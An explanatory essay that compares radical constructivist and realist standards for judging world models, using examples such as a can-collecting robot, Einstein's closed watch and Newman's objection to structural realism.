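# Constructivist and realist views of world models: whether an AI system's knowledge can work without being true

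## World models and two standards for judging them

A world model is anything in a system that lets it predict how its environment will change, especially in response to the system's own actions. A chess program that works out where each move leads has one, and so does a driver who slows down before an icy bend. People who study world models disagree about what makes one good. Realists judge a model by how well it matches an environment that exists independently of it. Radical constructivists, who follow the philosopher and psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld (1917–2010), hold that knowledge organises experience, and they judge it by its viability, meaning whether it lets its user reach chosen goals without running into obstacles. The two standards usually agree, because accurate models tend to work, but they lead to different judgements of a model that works without matching its environment.

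### Craik's small-scale model

The idea goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought predicts events much as an engineer's working model does. He took the existence of the external world and of causation for granted and described prediction in three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to further ones, and then translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge to the design. The result is roughly the same as if the person had built bridges haphazardly and tested them, although the mind contains no physical bridge.

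Machines can also model external processes. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. Craik calls it a model because its "relation-structure" is similar to that of the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the aspects under consideration. An organism that carries a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head can use it to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

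Craik's chapter already contains both standards. Similarity of relation-structure is a kind of match, but his reasons for having a model at all are practical. He says a model is cheaper, faster and more convenient to use, and helps an organism survive. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because anything other than the original must differ from it in some property. So even for Craik, the match is partial and covers the aspects that someone happens to care about.

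### A robot that collects cans

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act, made the idea precise enough to program. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton used the phrase "world model" for what his Dyna systems learned as they ran and then used for planning. The textbook he later wrote with Andrew Barto sets out the standard vocabulary in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, whose examples include a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

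A state space is the list of distinct situations used to describe an environment. The robot's state space has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also drive back to its base and recharge. The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. The textbook leaves these probabilities as symbols, but we can assume that searching on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2, and that searching on a low battery leaves it low half the time and runs it flat the other half. A search brings in 2 cans on average, each worth a reward of 1, unless the battery runs flat. If it does, the robot gets no cans and a reward of -3, because someone has to rescue and recharge it.

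A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. The robot might search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, or it might always search. A value function gives each state a number that measures how good the state is for a given goal. Here that number is the reward the robot can expect over its next two spells of work. Under the recharging policy, a high battery has a value of 2 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 0) = 3.6, and a low battery has a value of 0 + 2 = 2. Under the policy of always searching, the values are 3.5 and 0.25, so the recharging policy is better from either state.

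The robot's world model consists of its stored transition probabilities and expected rewards, which may differ from the real ones. Without a model, the robot could behave the same way by following a stored rule, "search on high, recharge on low", but it would predict nothing. Researchers call such systems model-free. A model helps when something changes, because the robot can use it to calculate a new policy instead of finding one by trial and error.

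A real battery's charge varies continuously, and the designer chose to distinguish two levels. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows a state to be anything an agent can know that might help it decide, provided the state includes whatever about the past makes a difference to the future. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such systems, instead defines a state as a complete description of what is happening in the world. An agent inside that world never sees the state directly and gets only observations, such as pixels or sensor readings. "State" can therefore mean either a useful way of sorting situations or the reality behind all observation, and choosing between those meanings is already close to choosing between constructivism and realism.

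### What people called a world model in 2026

By 2026 the term covered much more than transition probabilities. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, called its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and noted that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. *World Models* (2026), a survey, found no universally accepted definition. It reports that the term is still fairly precise in reinforcement learning, where it usually means a learned transition model and a reward predictor. Elsewhere people apply it to video generators that cannot predict the effect of an action. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object under the label, including interactive simulators and engines for making synthetic training data.

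Explicit definitions differ too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a definition that makes a world model more like a physics engine, with persistent and updatable representations of particular entities. It also describes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a Bayesian world model, which assigns probabilities to theories of the world without committing to a single one. Commercial interest has added to the disagreement. Reporting for the Beijing News from a Shanghai AI conference, 韦 (2026) found in *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* that nearly every company's definition fitted the work it was already doing. An investor there recalled a robotics firm that had pitched applications early in the year and was pitching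 world models three months later.

The looseness matters more because researchers grade the results differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may grade a world model by how realistic its frames look and a reinforcement-learning practitioner by whether it improves performance on a task, so nobody can compare the progress they report.

Those two grading schemes do not match realism and constructivism exactly, because looking realistic is not the realist's standard. World Labs sorts world models into renderers, which produce pixels for human eyes; simulators, which produce states; and planners, which produce actions. The buildings in a rendered drone shot may look flawless from above but stop making sense when someone tries to drive through the city below. The frames fit a viewer's experience because they match what the viewer would expect to see. The realist's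 standard is closer to the one World Labs sets for simulators, whose geometry and physics have to hold up under inspection. A planner that reliably gets the robot to the can meets the constructivist's standard, regardless of what is inside the planner.

### Existence, match and check

Arguments about constructivism often run together three claims:

- *Existence*: a world exists independently of minds.
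- *Match*: a model can correspond to that world.
- *Check*: someone can find out whether it does.

Philosophers already distinguish metaphysical realism from scientific realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) defines metaphysical realism as the view that the world is as it is, however anyone takes it to be. A person can hold this view and still believe that science is badly wrong about what the world contains. According to the same encyclopedia's *Scientific Realism*, scientific realists hold that the world is mind-independent, but also that theories make literal claims about it which are true or false, and that the best theories amount to knowledge of it.

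A realist about world models requires existence and match, but she doesn't require that anyone be able to check them. Presumably nobody will ever find out whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock, yet for a realist the claim that he did is true if he sneezed and false if he did not. In the same way, the robot's figure for the risk of a flat battery can be right or wrong even if nobody ever tests it. Realism doesn't require certainty either. Most scientific realists think that evidence can support a claim of match, but they are generally fallibilists, meaning that they accept that even a well-supported theory might be mistaken.

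Von Glasersfeld does not deny that a world exists apart from experience. Critics often accused him of denying it, and in *Knowing without Metaphysics* (1991) he replied that he had never said there was no such "ontic" world, only that we cannot know it. This separates him from idealists, who hold that there is no world outside the mind. But it would go too far to say that he affirms an ontic world, because he thought we cannot even imagine what "to exist" would mean without space and time, which he considered our own constructions.

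In the encyclopedia article *Constructivism in Education*, von Glasersfeld (1989) wrote that knowledge "cannot and need not" be true in the sense of matching reality. The "cannot" rests on an old sceptical argument that nobody can compare a representation with the thing as it was before anyone experienced it. The "need not" is a claim about what knowledge is for. The two claims are separable. Someone could accept that a model only has to be viable and still think that many viable models do match reality, and that people have decent evidence of it. A realist could also grant that a perfect check is impossible and still treat matching reality as the goal.

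### Milder and different constructivisms

Much of what is called constructivism is compatible with realism. Von Glasersfeld stated his theory as two principles. The first is that a knower actively builds knowledge and does not passively receive it. The second is that the function of cognition is adaptive, and that it serves to organise the world of experience, not to discover reality as it is in itself. He called accepting only the first principle "trivial" constructivism; radical constructivism accepts both. A realist has no reason to object to the trivial version. A robot that learns its transition probabilities by driving around an office has built its own model, and that model may still match the office.

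*Knowing without Metaphysics* also describes how to recognise the trivial version of constructivism: professionals treat other people's knowledge as subjective construction but never doubt the objectivity of their own. An AI engineer can easily do the same. She can compare the robot's stored probabilities with a log of what the battery did, so the check that von Glasersfeld ruled out looks simple to her. He would presumably have answered that she is comparing the robot's model with her own experience of the office, which she has organised with her own concepts.

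This answer is weaker when the engineer programmed the environment herself, as researchers often do, because she typed in the true transition probabilities. Von Glasersfeld might even have granted this. He took from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico the principle that to know something is to know what its parts are and how someone put them together, so people can know what people have made. That principle does not help with an ordinary office, where nobody has a list of the true probabilities.

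Social constructivists hold that social processes construct truth, so what is true depends partly on a culture and its history. Von Glasersfeld held instead that each individual constructs her own concepts and that nobody else can do it for her. Other people are part of the environment in which those concepts have to work. In *Knowing without Metaphysics*, he gives the example of meeting a friend after a night of snow. You know from experience that the longer road is quicker in snow, and you predict that your friend will take it. If he does, and gives the reason you had in mind, your reasoning will start to seem like a fact independent of both of you. Von Glasersfeld thought this kind of corroboration was the only objectivity available. It makes a construct more solid for the person who holds it, but it does not make the construct match reality, and two friends can corroborate each other's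 mistakes.

### A false model that works

The robot's model might contain one wrong number. It might give a low battery a 0.3 chance of surviving a search when the true chance is 0.5. With the false number, the expected reward over two spells of work is −0.55 for searching both times from a low battery and 2 for recharging first. The robot therefore recharges, as it would with the true number. Because it never searches on a low battery, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. By the standard of viability nothing is wrong with the model, although a realist counts the false number as an error.

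Now suppose the penalty for a flat battery falls from three cans to half a can. With the true number, searching from a low battery is worth 2.125 and recharging is worth 2, so the robot should search. With the false number, the robot values searching at only 1.725, so it recharges instead. The model is as inaccurate as before, but its error now leaves the robot with fewer cans.

The robot example shows that a false model can do everything required of it for one fixed task. It is much less clear whether a false model is enough for a system that has to pursue many goals, or goals that its designers did not foresee. Most of the disagreement that mathematics or experiment could settle is about such systems.

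Whether a false model that works counts as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. On the usual view, knowledge is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true, so the robot never knew how risky it was to search on a low battery, even while its model worked. In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, von Glasersfeld instead described knowing as a search for "fitting ways of behaving and thinking". By that definition, the robot knew what it needed to know until the penalty for a rescue changed.

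## Viability as a replacement for truth

In *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory* (1981), von Glasersfeld wrote that concepts and theories are viable as long as they "more or less reliably get us what we want". He intended viability to replace truth, and he denied that it was evidence of truth. A theory that has worked for three hundred years has got past the obstacles it met, but he thought this did not show that it depicts the real world. He judged his own theory the same way, offering it as a useful way to think about knowledge without claiming that it was true.

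### Fit and match

Von Glasersfeld explained the difference by contrasting "match" with "fit". A realist looks for knowledge that matches reality in the way that someone repairing a wall looks for paint that matches the colour already on it. Von Glasersfeld said this match requires some equivalence of relations, sequence or characteristic structure, rather than coloured pictures in the mind. This is close to Craik's similarity of relation-structure.

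A key fits if it opens the lock, and it doesn't have to resemble the lock or any other key. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb (1983), in *Knowledge as Environmental Fit*, imagined a burglar who might get through a door with a paper clip, a bobby pin, a credit card or a skeleton key. They thought anyone facing a new problem is in the burglar's position. Any method that reaches the goal will do, and questions of speed and neatness come later.

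Von Glasersfeld added that the fit "describes a capacity of the key, not of the lock". This seems only half right, because the fit depends on both. An ordinary pin lock turns only if the key's cuts lift every pin to the right height, so a working key shows what those heights are. A burglar who gets in with a credit card learns nothing about the pins, but he learns that the door has a spring latch and that nobody turned the deadbolt. Success, like failure, therefore rules out some locks, and von Glasersfeld went too far in saying that it gives no clue about the objective world. He would presumably have replied that pins and latches are part of the burglar's experience, but that reply depends on a general argument about experience that the key analogy does not support.

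### Piaget, natural selection and the thermostat

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children form concepts such as space, time and lasting objects. Von Glasersfeld took from him the idea that cognition is a way of adapting to the world as the organism experiences it. In Piaget's account, a child first assimilates a new thing to a concept she already has, ignoring whatever the concept leaves out. If the thing then behaves unexpectedly, she may accommodate it by attending to a feature she had ignored and changing her concepts.

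Von Glasersfeld and Cobb describe a child who catches a bright beetle and puts it with her marbles. A moment later the marbles are still there but the beetle is crawling away, so she needs a more sophisticated model, in which some things move by themselves. Her failed expectation is enough to make her revise her concept. She never has to compare the concept with the beetle as it is apart from her experience. Piaget extended adaptation from survival to mental equilibrium, so a concept can fail by clashing with the child's other concepts even if it doesn't endanger her.

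Von Glasersfeld had a strict view of what "adapted" means in biology. Organisms vary for reasons unrelated to their environment, those that can't live in it die out, and biologists call the rest adapted. He gave the example of Athens, Georgia, where cardinals, cockroaches, bats, snakes and catfish all survive by completely different means. The environment did not determine any of these solutions, and countless others might have worked. He concluded that the survivors reveal nothing about what the environment is like in itself. The catfish are a problem for this conclusion, because we can infer from their presence that Athens has water.

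He admitted that the analogy with evolution was imperfect. An organism can't change its genes when they prove unsuitable, but a thinker can abandon a plan that isn't working and try another. He remarked that philosophers rarely die of their inadequate ideas. Evolution also has no goals, whereas an idea can be viable only in relation to someone's goal, and some of people's goals have nothing to do with survival.

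The third source was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979), in *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, drew on William Powers, an engineer who modelled living things as hierarchies of feedback loops. In each loop, a comparator subtracts a sensor's signal from a reference value, and the difference, called the error signal, makes an effector act until the difference is gone. Higher loops act by setting the reference values of lower ones.

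A thermostat is a single loop of this kind. In *Cybernetics as a Directive in the Art of Living* (1999), von Glasersfeld argued that such mechanisms control only their own sensations and "know nothing of an environment", although an observer would say that the thermostat controls the room's temperature. If you hold an ice pack against the sensor, the thermostat will heat a room that is already warm. He thought organisms are in the same position, and argued in *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self* that an organism can learn which of its activities remove which error signals without knowing anything about an outside reality.

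Powers drew a different conclusion from his own model. He agreed that the brain constructs its perceptions and that their relation to outside things is probably unknowable. But he also wrote, in *Radical Constructivism and PCT* (2023), that his models "strongly suggest an objective reality", because a control system acts on its perceptions through a world it doesn't perceive, and it has to find out how its actions really affect them. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that the heating comes on when the reading is too high, the room will keep getting hotter. A thermostat doesn't need to represent walls or weather, but its wiring has to match the direction in which the heater moves the reading, which is a fact about the heater and the room.

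Organisms can also act in ways that distinguish between the possible causes of a signal. Richards and von Glasersfeld quote Powers's observation that a single visual signal would be the same whether its source was an exploding star or fluorescence inside the eyeball. That is true of one signal, but if you turn your head, a glow inside the eyeball moves with you and a star doesn't. The feedback model supports the claim that an organism has only its signals to go on. That doesn't mean the signals carry no information about their sources.

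### The comparison argument

In the 1930s, as a student of mathematics, von Glasersfeld treated Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* as his bible. Then he noticed a sentence saying that to discover whether a picture is true or false, we must compare it with reality. He couldn't see how anyone could make that comparison, and he later realised that ancient sceptics had asked the same question. Suchting (1992), in *Constructivism Deconstructed*, complained that von Glasersfeld's constructivism involves very little argument, but this part of it can be set out in steps:

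1. To check whether a model matches reality, people have to compare it with reality.
2. People reach reality only through experience.
3. So people only ever compare a model with more experience.
4. So they should drop matching as a standard and ask only whether the model is viable.

Von Glasersfeld and Cobb compare checking a model against reality to working out a telescope's magnification when nothing seen through it can be seen or measured in any other way. This assumes that we can check a model only by putting it side by side with reality, but scientists usually check models indirectly. Nobody has seen the Earth's outer core, but seismologists infer that it is liquid, partly because shear waves, which can't travel through liquid, don't pass through it.

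In their critique *Science Education*, the philosophers of education McCarthy and Sears (2000) describe this kind of check in general terms. People test their beliefs in later interactions with the world, and true beliefs tend to pass while false ones tend to fail. A constructivist can answer that viability just means passing such tests, and that a false theory may pass them too. Riegler (2001), in *Towards a Radical Constructivist Understanding of Science*, calls the argument from the success of science to realism "logically inconclusive", and he is right if the argument is meant as a proof.

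Most realists are fallibilists, so they don't need a proof. Von Glasersfeld himself remarked, in a parenthesis, that theories either prove reliable or do not, unless we introduce probability and so give up the requirement that knowledge be certain. Much of his case targets opponents who want certainty, and it has less force against someone who says only that the evidence makes a liquid core very likely.

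The claim that people reach reality only through experience could mean that experience is how they find out about apples, which hardly anyone denies. It could also mean that people find out only about their experience and never about apples, which is much more controversial and doesn't follow from the first reading. The philosopher David Stove ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world. According to *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (2002), the winner was the inference that because we can know things only as they are related to us, we can't know them as they are in themselves. The article compares this inference to "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see".

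Von Glasersfeld sometimes writes as if he accepted this inference, but he also has a better version of the argument. An apple looks yellow and tastes sweet, and the only way to check these perceptions is to look, taste or touch again. Someone might see an apple perfectly well and still be unable to prove it without relying on her senses. The parody about eyes doesn't refute this version. The conclusion of this version, though, is only that nobody can verify the senses without using them, which leaves open whether they are accurate.

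On the modest reading, it does follow that we can only compare experience with experience, and this leaves ordinary checking mostly as it was. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb imagine someone who sees a dark patch on the lawn. If it is gone when she looks again, she blames tired eyes. If it is still there, she might walk out and feel something wet and sticky, and then ask her spouse to look. With each success she treats the patch as more real, although she has only compared experiences with each other.

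A realist can accept this story and add that her eyes, her hand and her spouse agree because something is on the lawn. Von Glasersfeld can't give that explanation as a claim about the world beyond experience, because in his theory the spouse, as she knows him, is also one of her constructs. He would say that his theory covers only knowing, not what exists. That reply is consistent, but it leaves unexplained an agreement for which the realist offers an explanation.

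The argument is weakest where it drops truth as a standard, because it moves from what people can find out to what they should aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes the theory, in its broad sense, as the view that truth consists in a relation to reality. The philosophy blog post *Truth in the Culture War* (2019) points out that this definition doesn't settle how people come to know the truth, or whether they can. If everyone lived inside a convincing simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, their everyday beliefs would be false by this definition even if nobody could ever discover it. Being unable to verify that beliefs match reality doesn't show that they don't match, or that the idea of a match is empty.

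McCarthy and Sears's main objection is to replacing truth with viability. They accept that we can always be wrong about which of our beliefs are true, but they do not think this is a reason to remove truth from the concept of knowledge. Even the most viable belief can be false, so viable beliefs are only candidates for knowledge. They suggest reading "belief" wherever von Glasersfeld writes "knowledge", which they find turns most of his paradoxes into a sensible account of how people form beliefs. They also say that people need the distinction between belief and knowledge in practice, because without it nobody would try to find out which beliefs are true.

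The claim that every belief is viable for as long as someone holds it is too strong. A gambler can keep believing in his betting system while it ruins him. So viability excludes some beliefs, and the dispute is about whether it excludes enough to replace truth.

### Whether an unusable standard does any work

Constructivists reply that a standard nobody can apply is useless, whatever it means. *Knowing without Metaphysics* calls matching reality an "untestable requirement", and Riegler says that constructivists should neither affirm nor reject reality but consider it irrelevant. Two engineers might be choosing a model for the can-collecting robot, one wanting a model that matches the office and the other a viable one. If they run the same tests and keep the same model, it is hard to see what the first engineer's extra demand has achieved.

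By McCarthy and Sears's practical reasoning, an engineer who suspects that the robot's model is false, even though the robot is doing well, has a reason to make it search on a low battery and record what happens. An engineer who cares only about how many cans it collects today has no such reason, but a constructivist who expects the robot's goals to change would run the same test. Von Glasersfeld's ideal scientist looks for theories that get past the obstacles in every realm of experience, so she looks for failures as eagerly as any realist. Constructivists can therefore get much of the practical benefit of truth by requiring viability across a wider range of experience.

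The reply also causes some trouble for viability. People can check whether a model has worked so far, but anyone choosing one wants to know whether it will work in the future. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb accept David Hume's point that there is no logical reason why the future should resemble the past, so nobody can certify future viability either. If viability is still useful without a guarantee, the lack of one shouldn't by itself make truth useless. The two cases aren't quite parallel, though, because people will eventually see whether the model works, but they can never compare it with reality apart from all experience.

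The argument establishes that success at a goal never proves by itself that a model matches its environment. Anyone who claims a match also has to show that a mismatch would have hindered success. Nobody can show this for the robot on its original task, because its false number did not affect what it did. The case for a liquid outer core is stronger, because a solid one would have let the shear waves through.

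### Einstein's watch

Von Glasersfeld's favourite illustration came from Einstein and Infeld's *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), which calls physical concepts "free creations of the human mind" and compares a physicist to a man trying to understand a watch that he can't open. The man sees the hands move and hears the ticking, and he may picture a mechanism that would explain everything he observes. But he can't be sure that his picture is the only one that would, and he can never compare it with the real mechanism or even imagine what such a comparison would mean.

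Two contradictory models of a watch can be equally good for telling the time. The minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. One person might suppose that the gears between the hands slow the motion in two stages, by a factor of 3 and then 4. Another might suppose factors of 2 and 6. Since 3 × 4 = 2 × 6 = 12, both models always predict the same positions of the hands, though at most one model is true.

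Some disagreements about a closed watch are easier to resolve. If one man thinks a hand-wound spring drives it and the other thinks a battery does, they can leave it in a drawer for a month and see whether it stops. This gives them evidence about the mechanism without opening the case. The watch example therefore supports the claim that several pictures may remain consistent with observation, but it gives no reason to think that all of them will.

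The watch is also an odd illustration for someone who wants to leave reality out of the account, because it presupposes a mechanism inside the case. With a real watch, the man could ask a jeweller to open it. Looking inside would be more experience, as a constructivist would say, but it would settle whether the gears work in stages of 3 and 4. So for watches, it makes sense to compare a picture with a hidden mechanism. Einstein and Infeld must mean that physicists have no way to look inside. That is a claim about what people can observe, and it doesn't make it meaningless to ask what is there.

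In *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, von Glasersfeld (2001) quotes Einstein and Infeld's analogy of a man trying to understand a closed watch, but he stops where they say the man can never compare his picture with the real mechanism. Einstein and Infeld then say that the man certainly believes his picture will become simpler and explain a wider range of his impressions as his knowledge grows. He may also believe that knowledge has an ideal limit, which the human mind approaches, and call that limit "the objective truth".

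With those sentences included, Einstein and Infeld support von Glasersfeld less than the shortened quotation suggests, because he rejected the idea that science gets steadily closer to truth. But the sentences don't quite express realism about matching either. They describe what the man believes and may call truth, and they define truth as the limit of improving knowledge rather than as agreement with the mechanism. Von Glasersfeld knew that Einstein didn't always think like a constructivist. He took the remark that God does not play dice as a sign that Einstein believed human reason could grasp the structure of the universe.

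### Viable for what

A model's viability is relative to a goal and a range of experience. A model $M$ is viable for a goal $G$ over a range of experience $R$ if someone who relies on $M$ reaches $G$ reliably enough in the situations that make up $R$. Truth as correspondence does not depend on a goal or a range of experience. If a model assigns a battery a 0.5 chance of surviving a search, that probability is right or wrong whatever anyone wants to do with the battery.

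Von Glasersfeld's example was Newton's physics, which he said is viable for mechanics and working engineers but not for some specialised scientists. The online essay *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* makes a similar point about someone who designs both cannons and GPS systems. Newton's mechanics may be the better model for the cannons, because relativity would complicate the calculations without noticeably improving the aim. The difference matters for GPS because satellite clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels about 11 kilometres in that time. The more useful model depends on the job, but on the usual view relativity is always more accurate.

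Whether a belief is viable depends on the range of a person's experience, even if the goal stays the same. Von Glasersfeld imagined a bricklayer who builds only with bricks and finds that every door and window needs an arch above it. If he decides that this is a law of the world, he has mistaken a limit of his materials for a limit of reality, because a long enough beam could replace the arch. His belief that openings need arches is viable as long as he uses only bricks, and he might never have a reason to doubt it.

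The bricklayer example also makes it harder to say what a failure reveals. Von Glasersfeld held that the real world becomes apparent only where our constructions break down, but he thought many obstacles, perhaps all, come from our own earlier constructions. Riegler uses this idea to explain why people can't construct whatever they like. He says constructs depend on each other, as the places you can reach depend on whether you travel by road or on foot. This explains why it is hard to change one belief without changing others, but it explains less well why someone stumbles on a stair in the dark when she believed there was no stair and none of her other beliefs conflicted with that.

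Von Glasersfeld and Cobb say that some constraints on experience are "altogether outside our control". If so, when a model fails because of one of them, we learn at least a little about the outside world, namely that it isn't the sort of world in which that model works.

Whether people keep a viable model also depends on its rivals. Strictly speaking, von Glasersfeld treated fit as all or nothing, like survival, and said that ranking the models that fit requires further values such as economy or simplicity. But his definition includes the phrase "more or less reliably", which allows degrees. In *Knowing without Metaphysics* he writes that we drop or modify our constructs when they fail too often and we can build more reliable ones. A weather rule that is right six days in ten may be worth keeping until somebody offers one that is right nine days in ten. It may then be worth replacing, although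 it is as accurate as before.

Von Glasersfeld often stressed that more than one model can be viable, so viability can't always settle a disagreement. Both pictures of the watch are viable for someone who only wants to know the time. But a repairer who has to order a replacement gear without opening the case needs the right picture, because a gear cut for the wrong one won't keep the hands in step.

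## What it would mean for a model to match the world

The repairer's picture of the watch has to show correctly which gear turns which, and how fast, but it doesn't have to be made of the same material as the watch. Realists about world models usually mean something like this when they say a model matches the world, and mathematicians have exact definitions of this kind of match.

### Maps with and without detail

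Suppose the can-collecting robot works in an office of four rooms. Its base opens onto a corridor, the corridor also opens onto a kitchen and a meeting room, and one more door joins the kitchen to the meeting room. If you draw a dot for each room, and a line between two dots whenever a door joins their rooms, your map has the same structure as the office. Mathematicians call two such systems isomorphic. An isomorphism pairs each room $x$ with its own dot $f(x)$, leaving no dot over, in such a way that

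$$x \text{ and } y \text{ share a door} \iff f(x) \text{ and } f(y) \text{ share a line}.$$

When dots on a map stand for rooms, they don't have to look like rooms, and the distances between them don't matter. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, by the mathematician Max Newman (1928), uses the example of a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. Such a map has no spatial layout to copy, but it can still be right or wrong about who knows whom.

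A homomorphism is a looser match that can drop detail by representing several rooms with one dot. It requires only that if two rooms share a door, their dots share a line or are the same dot. You could merge the kitchen and the meeting room into one dot for the break area, which leaves the base, corridor and break area as three dots in a row. This requirement alone is too easy to meet, because a single dot meets it for any building, and so does a map with lines between all its dots. You can learn more from a coarse map if the mapmaker also draws a line only where at least one door joins the two areas.

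By that rule, everything on the three-dot map is true. The robot can use it to work out that it must cross the corridor to get from its base to the break area, but not that it could then go straight from the kitchen to the meeting room. A map that also joined the base directly to the break area would be about as simple but false, because no door connects them. Newman gives the London Underground as an example of a system that suits this treatment. He thought the best guide to its structure would be a separate plan of each station, plus the kind of map passengers use, which shows each station as a single dot. The passengers' map leaves out the staircases, but nobody considers it false for that reason.

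So a constructivist can't use the fact that every model simplifies to argue that no model matches its subject. She could object that the mapmaker merged two rooms because of what the robot needed, and that a different purpose would have led to a different map. That is true, but the purpose only determines what the map is meant to show, and whether the map shows it correctly depends on the actual doors.

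Some models contain known falsehoods as well as omissions. Physics students often calculate how long a dropped object takes to fall by ignoring air resistance. The answer is nearly right for a cannonball but badly wrong for a feather. A realist can call the model approximately true for cannonballs and state its error, just as she can measure how far the robot's stored probabilities are from the true ones. But whether an error of a tenth of a second is small depends on what someone wants the answer for, so these idealisations support constructivism more than omissions do.

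A world model also has to match how its environment changes. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $h(s)$ be the simplified state that the model uses in place of $s$, and let $M$ be the model's own prediction. Leaving chance aside, the model is a homomorphic match if

$$h(T(s,a)) = M(h(s), a)$$

for every state and action. You then get the same result by acting and simplifying afterwards as you do by simplifying first and then predicting.

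Many simplifications fail this condition. Suppose the battery holds four quarters of charge, the robot counts three or four quarters as high, and each search uses one quarter. A search from a full battery leaves it high, but a search from three quarters leaves it low, so no single prediction about searching on "high" is right in both cases. The robot could instead store an average, such as a 0.8 chance of staying high, which would be accurate as long as four out of five such searches started from a full battery. If the robot changed its habits, the figure would become wrong even though the battery hadn't changed. To avoid this, every charge level that counts as high must have the same chance of ending up low after a search. Whether a grouping meets that requirement depends on the battery, even though the designer chose the grouping.

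### Newman's objection

Structure alone is too easy to find, a problem Newman raised against the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing about its intrinsic qualities. Newman compared such knowledge to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture.

Any four objects can be made isomorphic to the office. For example, we can pair a stapler with the robot's base, a mug with the corridor, a plant with the kitchen and a shoe with the meeting room, then call two objects "linked" whenever a door joins the rooms they are paired with. The same method works for any structure and any set with the right number of members, because we can always define the relation by the pairing. So if all we know is that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, we know only how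 many things the world contains.

A large neural network contains billions of numbers, and someone free to choose any labels and relations could find a plan of an office among them, or among the molecules of the office wall. This is a problem for anyone who claims that a machine's world model matches its environment. Researchers who train probes, simple decoders that read properties of the environment from a network's activity, have to guard against a version of the same problem.

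Newman thought the obvious response, excluding made-up relations such as "linked", would fail. He imagined four events named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a structure that joins $a$ to each of the others but doesn't join the others to each other. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has exactly that structure. This relation is trivial, but it isn't made up, because it has content beyond a list of pairs. To exclude trivial relations between events that nobody perceives, we would have to treat "importance" as one of the basic qualities of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

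He concluded that Russell had to accept that people know at least one relation directly, and suggested "causal proximity", which holds roughly between events that are next to each other in space and time. He thought this raised a problem, because anyone who claims to know one non-structural fact about the unperceived world can fairly be asked why they can't know others.

World models allow a more specific reply, because both the office and the robot contain relations that nobody is free to invent. In the office, the relations that matter are causal, such as a door letting the robot through and a wall blocking it. In the robot, they are the relations its planning program uses. If you delete the stored connection between the kitchen and the meeting room, the robot will take the corridor instead. The dust on its casing might also be isomorphic to the office under some choice of labels, but wiping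 it off wouldn't change the robot's route.

In the equation above, this means the environment fixes $T$ and the robot's machinery fixes $M$. Someone could still force a match by choosing a convenient $h$, the rule that says which internal state stands for which room, but the robot's sensors limit that choice. If the camera puts the robot into a particular internal state whenever it is in the kitchen, that state stands for the kitchen. The model matches if the predictions the robot computes from that state agree with what happens next. Von Glasersfeld's objection, that we know $T$ only through our own experience of the office, is about checking for a match and doesn't make the definition empty.

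### From truth to success and back

Realists can use this idea of a match to explain why models work. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the basic connection in "Facts and Propositions" (1927), using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we might therefore call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, which is true if they are.

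In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte developed this idea into success semantics, a theory of what beliefs are about. Whyte defines truth as the property of a belief that is enough to get you what you want when you act on it. This resembles viability, except that acting on the belief has to succeed whatever you want. The robot's false figure of 0.3 was viable while the penalty for a flat battery was three cans. It wasn't true by Whyte's definition, because it led the robot to the worse choice when the penalty fell to half a can. On this account a true belief is, roughly, one that would be viable for every goal to which it is relevant, and a condition in the world makes it so, such as whether the caterpillars are poisonous.

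But true beliefs don't always lead to success. You may be right that there is milk in the fridge and still not get any because you trip over the cat. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* reports that some philosophers reject the principle because it seems to imply that every failure is due to a false belief. A defender can reply that you also falsely believed, without ever thinking about it, that nothing was in your way. The paper argues that the principle, properly understood, doesn't require too much of belief. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) thinks that this kind of revision leaves the theory's main problems unsolved.

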